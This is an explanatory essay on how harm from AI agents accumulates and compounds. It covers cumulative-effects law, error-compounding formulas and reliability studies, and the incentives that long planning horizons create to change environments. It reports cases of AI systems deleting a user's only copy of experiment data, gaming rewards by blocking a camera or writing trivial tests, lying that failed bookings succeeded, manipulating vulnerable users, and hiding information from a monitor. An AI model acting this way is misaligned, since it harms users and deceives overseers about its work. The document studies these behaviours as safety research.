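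Under this definition, an agency reviewing a permit to fill in a wetland has to look at how much wetland will remain once everyone has finished filling, and at how much the permit contributes to the loss. It does not need to answer Parfit's question by deciding whether that one permit is perceptibly harmful.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis*, part of a 1997 handbook for federal agencies, lists eight ways in which effects accumulate. They include frequent repetition, as when loggers cut a forest faster than it grows back; time lags, as with exposure to carcinogens; and thresholds beyond which a system changes fundamentally. This use of "cumulative" is much broader than the definitions above because it also covers delayed harm. The handbook explains that repeated disturbances cause cumulative damage when a second one arrives before the ecosystem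 has recovered from the first, which fits the formula for healing harm.

"Compounding" has another meaning in the handbook. It refers to effects from several sources or pathways, and the example is two or more pesticides that do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. A simple formula for two contributions a and b is:

H = a + b + kab

If k is positive, the contributions make each other worse, and if k is negative, they partly cancel out. Two pesticides can interact this way in a single afternoon without the damage growing afterwards. Finding such an interaction between two AI agents would therefore not show that their harm grows over time.

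The handbook also recommends starting from the thing that might suffer, such as a river or a neighbourhood, and counting everything that affects it. A review that starts from one project tends to miss the combined effect of many. According to the Council on Environmental Quality, decisions by more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. Many agencies ignored the requirement. Of 89 short environmental assessments that agencies announced in the first half of 1992, only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions.

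The definition is no longer in force. A 2020 rule repealed it, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) records, and a 2022 rule restored it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) then finalised the removal of all the council's NEPA regulations. The council argued that it may lack the power to bind other agencies now that President Trump has revoked the executive order behind the rules. This argument concerns the council's authority and does not address whether small effects add up. But the Interior Department went further in February 2026 by dropping its own requirement to analyse cumulative impacts, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports.

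### Naming the feedback and the channel

Anyone who calls a harm compounding should be able to name the feedback, the way existing harm produces more. In the warehouse, it is the heat from burning batteries. Rapid growth alone does not make a harm compounding. If a company doubles its number of agents every few months, the total harm can grow exponentially even though no harm causes any other. In the formula, h, the weekly addition, is rising while r is zero. If the company stopped adding agents, h would stay constant and the total would grow by the same amount every week, whereas with feedback it would keep accelerating.

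Writing about AI agents often leaves out feedback. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, warn that a minor early error can "cascade into high-impact actions". The phrase could describe an agent that misreads one digit and transfers a large sum to the wrong account, which is serious but involves no feedback. It could also describe feedback, as when an agent saves its mistake to a file, relies on the file the next day and makes a bigger mistake.

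Describing a harm as "systemic" also requires identifying the channel through which it spreads, such as a shared model, a chain of contracts or a market price. Chan and colleagues' phrase "pervasively embedded in society" describes the result without specifying the channel. The EU's AI Act is more specific. Its definition of systemic risk, as reproduced by the medical device consultancy Emergo by UL, covers significant effects of very capable general-purpose models that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". The channel here is the series of companies that build a model into their products and sell them on.

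Rent-setting software could spread harm through the landlords in a city who all follow the same program's recommendations, which would make the harm systemic. The harm would also be compounding if the program treated the rents it had already raised as evidence of what tenants will pay, and so recommended still higher ones. Otherwise, rents could still rise a little with every new lease, but the earlier increases would not be causing the later ones.

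## Compounding errors and compounding harms

Error compounding is the fall in an agent's chance of completing a task as mistakes accumulate over its steps. Compounding harm concerns the agent's effects on the world, and either can happen without the other. Software that recommends ever higher rents may be making no mistakes, since each recommendation brings in the extra revenue its owner wants, but it harms the tenants who pay those rents. A coding agent can make one mistake after another and hurt nobody if a programmer throws the broken code away.

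People confuse compounding errors with compounding harms because both start small and get worse over many steps, and because writers use the same verb for both. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that builds an early data table without filtering out deleted records. Every later analysis reuses the table, and the error "compound[s] into systematically inflated results". The error spreads through the task, but whether any harm compounds depends on what a company does with the figures. An accountant may spot the problem and rerun everything, or the company may borrow against sales it never made, miss its repayments and borrow more to cover them.

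### The chance of finishing a long task

In the simplest model of error compounding, a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task:

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable finishes it 90% of the time.

| Chance of getting one step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
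|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, spell out the two assumptions behind this formula. The chance of a mistake is the same at every step whatever happened before, and the agent never corrects itself. Solving for the length of task that an agent completes with probability s gives:

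H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success, the task length H is about 69 steps when each step is 99% reliable and 693 steps when each is 99.9% reliable. This improvement of less than one percentage point would look small on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent take on tasks ten times longer with the same chance of success.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. He assumed a constant hazard, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

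P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the task length and T is the agent's half-life, which is the same as METR's time horizon. If the model held for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a time horizon of about 12 hours, Claude would complete a quarter of 24-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about four hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

Ord found that a constant hazard rate fitted METR's research and engineering tasks well, which suggests that long tasks consist of many parts and that failing any one part means failing the whole task. He left open whether it fits other kinds of task, and Chen and colleagues still consider it an unsolved problem whether any general theory can predict long-horizon reliability. A good fit to average success rates also provides little evidence about how mistakes relate to each other within a single run.

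### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. At a constant error rate, that would mean about 95% accuracy per turn, well below its first-turn accuracy.

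To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. Many models did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history was entirely correct, which is an effect of length alone. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost no trouble with length but still did worse when their history was full of errors. Arike and colleagues similarly found that trading agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour.

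Versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning never referred back to those answers. Removing old turns from the history helped models that do not reason, but this works only if the task does not depend on those turns. Newer agents mostly run on reasoning models, so self-conditioning of this simple kind may matter less than it did in 2025.

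Mistakes can also persist for other reasons. In Vending-Bench, a test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson (2025), a model runs a simulated vending-machine business and must order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee over a long period. Each decision is easy, and the better models made a profit in most runs. But every model failed in some runs because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop largely unrelated to the business. The models rarely recovered, and the failures did not clearly coincide with the model's context filling up.

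The largest body of evidence comes from Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They collected 2,518 agent runs on benchmarks in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and for software engineering and computer use they also had a label for every step. In both of those domains, agents rarely went wrong straight after a correct step, but after a wrong step they went wrong again roughly half the time:

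| | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

After one wrong step, the next is therefore 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong, which is hard to explain if errors are independent. But this finding is observational, and some tasks are harder than others. A hard stretch of work would produce several mistakes in a row even if none caused the next. Sinha and colleagues changed the history and showed that earlier errors cause later ones, but only on their toy task. Together, the two studies are decent evidence that errors lead to more errors, but they don't establish how much of the 11-to-14-fold increase is due to this effect.

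With the software-engineering rates, about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. Because these errors cluster, an agent gets through 30 steps without one about 40% of the time, compared with 23% if they were independent. Clustering leaves more runs free of errors but makes the affected runs much worse, so the average error rate is a poor guide to how many runs will contain errors or how bad those runs will be.

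After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs overall, with rates of about 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback. A coding agent can learn from a failing test that something is wrong and from a passing test that the repair worked, whereas the computer-use tasks offered less feedback of this kind. Noticing the mistake made hardly any difference. In software engineering, agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they noticed, and in computer use they recovered 18% of the time when they noticed and 16% when they did not.

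These recovery rates warrant some caution. In about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery results as "directional", and their paper still contains placeholders for missing analyses.

Wang and colleagues found another departure from the simple formula, pⁿ, when they tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on web, operating-system, database and robotics tasks. As they added subtasks, success rates fell little at first and then sharply, whereas pⁿ falls by the same proportion with each added step. This is only weak evidence against a constant error rate, because each added subtask could require several new actions.

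### Solved tasks that did damage

These figures measure success at the assigned task. Rahman and colleagues also had AI models check the full record of each run for unsafe actions. One model found 65, none of them necessary for the task. Of the 65, 75% were irreversible, and most destroyed or overwrote files, data or databases.

In one run, the agent had to build a software project and got the message "No space left on device". It deleted the largest directory it could find, finished the build and passed the check. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost. Of well over a thousand runs scored as solved, between 3 and 14 included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them. A pass rate alone would not distinguish these runs from the other successes.

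The human labels show the difference between error and harm even more directly. The annotators had marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps, because the labels record whether a step leads away from a solution to the task. Deleting someone's experiment to free up disk space does not, so an agent trained only to avoid errors as these labels define them would have no reason to leave the experiment alone.

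None of this damage necessarily compounds. Losing an experiment is a single loss, however serious. Wang and colleagues describe a case of cumulative damage from another study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which agents kept storing large email attachments and memory files until the mail server stopped working. Each action was valid on its own, but the agents had no record of the total amount stored.

### Incoherent failures and wrong goals

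An agent that fails on a long task may have been steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or its actions may not have served any goal. The difference matters for the claim about goal-directedness because an agent whose failures are random can still wreck a database, but is unlikely to spend months reshaping a market.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to measure which kind of failure dominates. They usually ran each model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much the individual results differ from that average:

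Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = variance / error

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an error-incoherence of 0. When the score is close to 1, almost all of the error comes from inconsistency.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median for that question were still clearly more incoherent than the shorter runs, though about as accurate.

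The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second result was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, the models improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it consistently. Based on these results, they expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal.

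There are good reasons to doubt that the measure supports such a broad forecast. One is that incoherence can increase simply because a model improves. In the coding tasks, each unit test counts as 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. If a model passes a test with probability q, its error is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)² and its variance is q(1 − q). Incoherence is variance divided by error, which equals q, the pass rate. If a model's pass rate improves from 20% to 80%, its incoherence therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.8, even though it fails only a quarter as often.

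When there are many tests, the score also reflects whether a model always fails the same ones, which is closer to what Hägele and colleagues want to know. Comparing runs is most informative when their success rates are similar. Long and short runs on the same question have similar success rates, so the finding about reasoning length is fairly robust. The findings about model size are less robust, because larger models also make fewer errors.

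An agent's behavior can also vary between runs even when its goal stays the same. An agent that wants to pass a test by cheating might hard-code the expected answer in one run and disable the test in the next. Conversely, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably just has a false belief.

The study's main limitation is its choice of tasks. Hägele and colleagues think the objectives in their tasks were specified about right, which left little error from pursuing a wrong goal for the study to find. Where an objective is badly specified, they add, bias from that source could come to dominate as models become more capable and their other errors shrink. The rent-setting program is even further from the cases the study tested, because it might have no bias or variance when measured against its owner's objective and still make tenants pay more.

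### The four combinations

Error compounding and compounding harm can each occur without the other:

| Do errors compound? | Does harm compound? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A bank's lending agent underrates a healthy firm, saves the rating and builds later ratings on it. Firms that lose their credit go bankrupt, leave suppliers unpaid and bring them down too. |
| Yes | No | A model keeping a running total in an experiment copies its own mistakes. The total is badly wrong, and nobody relies on it. |
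| No | Yes | Rent-setting software does exactly what its owner asked. It takes the rents it has already raised as evidence of what tenants will pay, and raises them again. |
| No | No | An agent renames a folder of holiday photos correctly. |

In the lending example, the errors spread through the agent's saved ratings, while the harm spreads through unpaid bills. Correcting the ratings would stop new errors but would not bring back the bankrupt firms or pay their suppliers. A government could stop the chain of bankruptcies with emergency loans even if the agent kept rating firms badly.

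Reliability tests are least likely to catch the rent example, because engineers look for failed runs and here there are none. Making the software better at its task might make the harm worse.

### When higher reliability increases harm

Suppose that every completed task costs third parties an amount c and a failed attempt costs them nothing. The expected harm of one attempt is then:

Expected harm = pⁿ × c

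For a 100-step task, expected harm is 0.37c if the agent is 99% reliable at each step and 0.90c if it is 99.9% reliable. The improvement in reliability multiplies expected harm by about 2.5, although the agent's goal and method are unchanged. If the harm also causes further harm, as in the growth formula for compounding harm, c is only the starting amount.

The factor of 2.5 assumes that a failed task stays undone. If the operator restarts the agent until it succeeds, the less reliable agent needs 2.7 attempts on average and the more reliable one 1.1. Both eventually complete the task and cause harm c, so greater reliability saves the operator time but leaves the harm unchanged. Greater reliability can still increase harm indirectly, because a company that would never use an agent with a 37% success rate may use one with a 90% success rate for thousands of tasks.

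Completed tasks usually benefit someone as well, so more total harm does not necessarily leave the world worse off. If each task's benefit exceeds c, the benefits also grow by a factor of 2.5. The reversal shows only that reliability cannot be counted as a safety improvement without knowing how completed tasks affect other people.

Failed attempts often do damage too. If a failure costs f, and q = pⁿ is the chance of completing the task, the expected harm of one attempt is:

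Expected harm = q × c + (1 − q) × f

Raising the completion probability q replaces failures with completed tasks, so it reduces expected harm per task exactly when a failure does more harm (f) than a completed task (c). Suppose a failure does three times as much harm. Expected harm per task then falls from 2.27c to 1.19c when the agent's reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%. Total harm also falls, unless people respond by using the agent more than about 1.9 times as often.

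Reliability clearly helps in database migration. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that deletes the backup before it has finished transferring the data, leaving no copy to restore when the migration fails. A completed migration would normally hurt nobody, so c is close to zero and almost all the harm comes from failure. The same is true of an agent that pays invoices or books medical appointments. For such tasks, safety mostly requires making the agent more reliable.

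Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, provide some evidence that newer models do less damage of this kind. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. Their overall reliability score combines three qualities, namely whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with changed conditions and knows when it is likely to fail. They keep safety out of that score because an average could hide a rare disaster, and calculate it separately:

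Safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

Overall reliability improved only slightly across the two years of releases, but the newest models broke the rules far less often. In the customer-service tests, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. These mistakes hurt a customer or the airline, so greater accuracy reduces harm.

The rules in those tests covered unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong amounts, identity checks and attempts to get round company policy, and an AI model judged whether an agent had broken them. The rules protect the airline and the customers it is dealing with. If the airline's own policy were to charge the most each passenger would pay, an agent that followed it perfectly would get full marks. Rabanser and colleagues warn more generally that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated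 while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants. The higher charges in the airline example are even further from what the score measures, because the agent imposing them is doing what its user wants.

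## Why a longer planning horizon rewards changing the environment

An airline's pricing agent can charge each passenger the most they would currently pay. It might earn more by first changing how passengers behave, for instance by selling very cheap fares until people stop checking other airlines. This loses money at the start, so whether the strategy is worthwhile depends on how much weight the agent's objective gives to earnings in later months.

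### When a costly change pays off

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step as things are. It could instead spend one step changing its users or surroundings, earn nothing in that step, and earn 1.2 in every step afterwards. With a discount factor γ, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay, the two options are worth:

Leave things alone: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

Change them: 0 + 1.2γ + 1.2γ² + … = 1.2γ/(1 − γ)

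Making the change is worth more than leaving the environment alone when 1.2γ exceeds 1. This happens when γ is above about 0.83, which corresponds to an effective horizon longer than six steps. At γ = 0.5, the agent should leave the environment alone, because that is worth 2 and the change is worth only 1.2. At γ = 0.99, it should make the change, which is worth 118.8, compared with 100 for leaving the environment alone.

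For any gain g, the condition is (1 + g)γ > 1, which is the same as:

Effective horizon > 1 + 1/g

| Gain per step from the change | Effective horizon above which it pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 steps |
| 20% | 6 steps |
| 5% | 21 steps |
| 1% | 101 steps |

A longer horizon therefore makes more kinds of change worthwhile. An agent with an effective horizon of 10 steps has no reason to make a one-step change that raises its reward by less than about 11%, but at 100 steps a gain of just over 1% is enough. Slower changes require a longer horizon. If the agent must go without reward for k steps, the change is worthwhile only when (1 + g)γᵏ > 1, so a 20% gain that takes ten steps to set up requires an effective horizon above about 55 steps.

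Suppose the change makes other people lose c in every later step, and the objective ignores this loss. The condition for making the change stays the same because it doesn't include c. Over 100 steps without discounting, the agent gains 18.8 from the change. Other people lose 49.5 if c is 0.5 and 495 if c is 5, and the agent makes the change in both cases. If the objective subtracted the loss, the condition would be (1 + g − c)γ > 1, which no discount factor below 1 can satisfy when c is at least g. The harm therefore comes from a long horizon combined with a loss that the objective leaves out.

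A short horizon can be harmful too. Suppose a recommender can show clickbait that yields a reward of 1.2 now but drives some users away, reducing the reward to 0.9 per step afterwards. Showing it increases total discounted reward only when γ is below about 0.67, an effective horizon of less than three steps. A recommender with a longer horizon would not show the clickbait, because losing users lowers its own later reward.

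### Short-sighted agents that invest anyway

Designers can try to remove the incentive by setting the discount factor γ to 0, so that training counts only the reward in the current step. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether this works. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by getting better at prediction or by making its users more predictable.

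In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating reduces the agent's reward by 0.5 now and adds 1 in the next round, so it raises total discounted reward whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.5. Cooperation is harmless here, but it represents any action that gives up reward now to change the environment for more reward later. At γ = 0 the agent should defect every time, and agents with ordinary training almost always did.

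The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations the agents often cooperated, although each still learned with γ = 0. Agents that had cooperated in the previous round scored higher when compared, so selection favoured them. A prediction task showed the same pattern. Systems trained in populations predicted one number less accurately because this made another number easier to predict in the next step.

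Setting γ = 0 can fail to make an agent act short-sightedly, even without a population. Krueger and colleagues also tried this with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last move, so when it cooperated, it had usually just cooperated, and it credited the current move with the reward from the previous one.

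The researchers then simulated a news service in which seeing an article raises a user's interest in similar ones, and users who dislike the top article come back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it changed the audience and its interests faster. Above 60% accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, and at low accuracy it caused less. Interests shift in this simulation whatever the recommender does, so the experiment compares how fast and how far they move.

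Krueger and colleagues had some success with a remedy called context swapping, which repeatedly moves each agent to another copy of the environment so that a different agent gets the benefit of its investments. In the simple tests, this brought cooperation close to its normal level, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

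A system's planning horizon depends on the whole process that produces it as well as on the discount factor γ. A company that keeps whichever version of its recommender had the best quarter is selecting for results over a quarter, even if its engineers trained every version to maximise the next click.

### Recommenders that move people's tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared short-sighted and long-horizon recommenders on simulated users. The users' tastes were represented as directions on a circle and all started close together. Users in some parts of the circle chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The long-horizon recommender moved tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The short-sighted one had a similar but much weaker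 effect.

To judge these shifts, Carroll and colleagues scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained versions of both recommenders to maximise all three scores together, which penalises a recommender for moving tastes in unusual directions.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
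|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by showing items that its users would not originally have liked. With the penalty, it did best on both of the other measures, and its combined score of 16.05 beat the short-sighted version's 12.90. As in the formula with c, a longer horizon served the users' original tastes only when the objective counted the change in those tastes. The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%.

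Training with the penalty normally requires predicting how tastes will change. When Carroll and colleagues used a model learned from past choices instead of the simulation's true rules, the long-horizon recommender still scored 15.52 in total with the penalty, compared with 3.36 without it.

These users are simulated, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't estimate how strongly real recommenders change people's tastes. Random recommendations are also a debatable standard for how tastes would develop naturally.

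### Limiting the horizon on purpose

If a long planning horizon creates the incentive to change the environment, shortening the horizon should remove that incentive. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It focused on hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

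Their clearest test of the horizon's effect is a small grid where an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the designers expect the agent to deliver only one box. But an agent that first pushes a box in front of the camera can deliver both boxes. It loses a few hundredths for the extra steps and earns an extra 1, so blocking the camera is an investment like the one in the worked example, with a much larger return. Agents trained with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera.

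An agent that looks only one step ahead needs other guidance to do useful work. Google DeepMind's Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful it looks to an overseer who considers the future. The agent can still work towards a distant outcome, but training encourages only steps whose value the overseer can see. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives the agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, and that MONA removes this incentive. With MONA, the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

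In a more realistic test, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better code, although both versions received the same feedback. The setup is somewhat artificial because the researchers prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

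An agent trained with MONA will not learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. They advise against using MONA on current systems because they think designers can still notice most hacks and correct the reward. In the grid, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well when approval was less accurate.

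The overseer must also judge steps without seeing their real consequences. In another experiment, an agent summarised loan applications and then decided on them. Approval for each summary depended on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading it. The agent learned to write summaries that influenced the copy, so the hacking came back.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied how an imperfect overseer affects the camera task. In the data released with the original study, a neural network with ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases, while one trained with MONA and perfect approval never blocked it and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned model of it. His best agent never blocked the camera either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This may be mostly because he trained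 for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original.

It is uncertain how far this applies to current language-model agents. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves multi-turn tasks to future work and says only that reward hacking "may become more pronounced" over longer horizons.

### Manipulation that pays at once

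MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, and manipulating a user can take only one. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in conversations of one or two turns. In a therapy scenario, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to do harmful things such as abusing drugs, because those users rewarded it for agreeing.

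Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users easy to influence in this way. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Targeting earned more reward than treating everyone alike. It also made the harm hard to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

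In another scenario, a tool for booking flights and other tickets failed, and the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter such conversations out of the training data, the first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

Only the advice scenario resembles the worked example. The model learned to encourage a risky action because users who took it had a good experience and gave better ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic.

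The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour. They attribute this to unstable training and still expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training methods improve. They may be right, but their results are evidence about rewards that users can be manipulated into giving, and offer little evidence that planning makes manipulation worse.

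### Delayed harm without planning

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, show that a system can cause delayed harm without planning at all. In their model, a bank sets a minimum credit score for loans so as to maximise its immediate expected profit. Borrowers who repay gain points on their credit score, and borrowers who default lose points. If ρ is the probability that a borrower repays, the expected change in that borrower's score is:

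Δ = ρ × (points gained by repaying) − (1 − ρ) × (points lost by defaulting)

Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, it expects to profit only from borrowers whose chance of repayment is above 80%. Without outside constraints, a profit-seeking bank therefore lends only to people whose scores are expected to rise.

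The harm appears when the bank has to follow a fairness rule, such as one that requires it to lend to the same share of people in two groups. If one group has lower scores, the bank may have to lend to members of that group whose chance of repayment is only 60%, and their scores fall by 10 points on average. Enough such loans lower the average score of the group the rule was meant to protect. The damage appears only when people default, which can be long after the bank approved their loans.

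Liu and colleagues show that fairness rules can either raise or lower a group's average score, but not that they usually lower it. The rules are less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates how reliably the group repays. Profit-seeking alone is harmless in their model because they assume that a loan which is profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. A lender that earned enough from late fees could break this assumption, so profit-seeking could do harm even without a fairness rule.

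Designers can guard against delayed harm without building a system that plans. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) developed a classifier that accounts for long-term effects and proved that its probability of returning an unfair solution is below a limit the user sets.

### From incentive to behaviour

Delayed harm can occur without planning, and an incentive to change the environment doesn't always lead to such harm. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the system's reward, revealed if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system behaves that way. The formula in the worked example covers only whether an incentive is present.

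A system may fail to pursue an incentive because it never finds the strategy for doing so. Suppose a change to the environment requires ten particular actions in a row, each chosen from four options, and brings no reward until the end. An agent that tries actions at random has about a one in a million chance of succeeding on each attempt. A language model might find the strategy more easily, because its training data may include descriptions of similar ones.

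Earlier learning may also affect which strategies a system develops. In one version of the loan experiment, a monitor was supposed to penalise the agent for mentioning the applicant's nationality in its summary, and the agent learned to convey it through subtle wording instead. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality openly, but the agent still didn't do so. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject, and that this limited what it tried during training.

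MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates for long reward hacks, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model may still carry them out if its developers have already given it a character that favours them.

### What planning adds to a feedback loop

Many systems change their own future inputs without planning to. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* mentions predictive policing, in which police watch high-crime neighbourhoods more closely, record more crimes there and so have more reason to watch them. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) treats the lending model as a case of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts.

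In a loop of this kind, no step depends on a later reward. The rent-setting software that learns from its own increases can keep raising rents even if it maximises only the current month's revenue. It would not lower rents for a year to drive a competing landlord out of business, because each month of low rents would count as a loss. A program with a long enough horizon could accept that loss if higher rents later made up for it. Planning can therefore also lead to changes that reduce reward at first, including those whose steps are useless on their own, like blocking a camera.

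A planner also selects the changes that serve its objective, so it can stop a loop that would hurt its results and start one that would improve them. Without planning, a simple loop amplifies whatever the system is doing, which may reduce its reward later. Planning therefore makes an incomplete objective more dangerous and a good one more useful, as the recommenders with and without a penalty showed.

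Harm from a planner can be harder to notice early on. In the worked example, the agent that makes the change is behind for the first five steps, level after the sixth, and ahead from the seventh. If the software lowered rents for a year before raising them again, tenants would welcome the lower rents, and researchers whose trial ended before the rise would conclude that the software had made housing cheaper.

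The test for a distant goal, changing only the distant consequences, can also distinguish a planner from a simple feedback loop. Suppose the landlord's program is updated to reflect that the building will be sold next month and that nothing after the sale counts. A program that was keeping rents low to drive out a competitor would have no reason to continue, while one that treats its own increases as evidence of market demand would keep raising rents until the sale.

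## Irreversibility and lock-in as measures of severity

The severity of a harm depends partly on how far it can be repaired. If a landlord's program overcharges a tenant, the landlord can refund the money with interest. But if the higher rent has already forced her to leave the city and move her children to another school, a refund doesn't give the family back the years they would have spent there.

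### Undoing, compensating and choosing again

People call a harm irreversible in at least four different situations:

- Nobody can undo the effect, because no later action brings back what was there before. Death is the clearest case.
- Someone could undo the effect, but only with a lot of money, time or effort.
- Nobody can undo the loss, but the victim can get something else that they value just as much.
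- Earlier choices have made the alternatives unavailable or too costly to adopt. This is lock-in, and it concerns future choices more than past losses.

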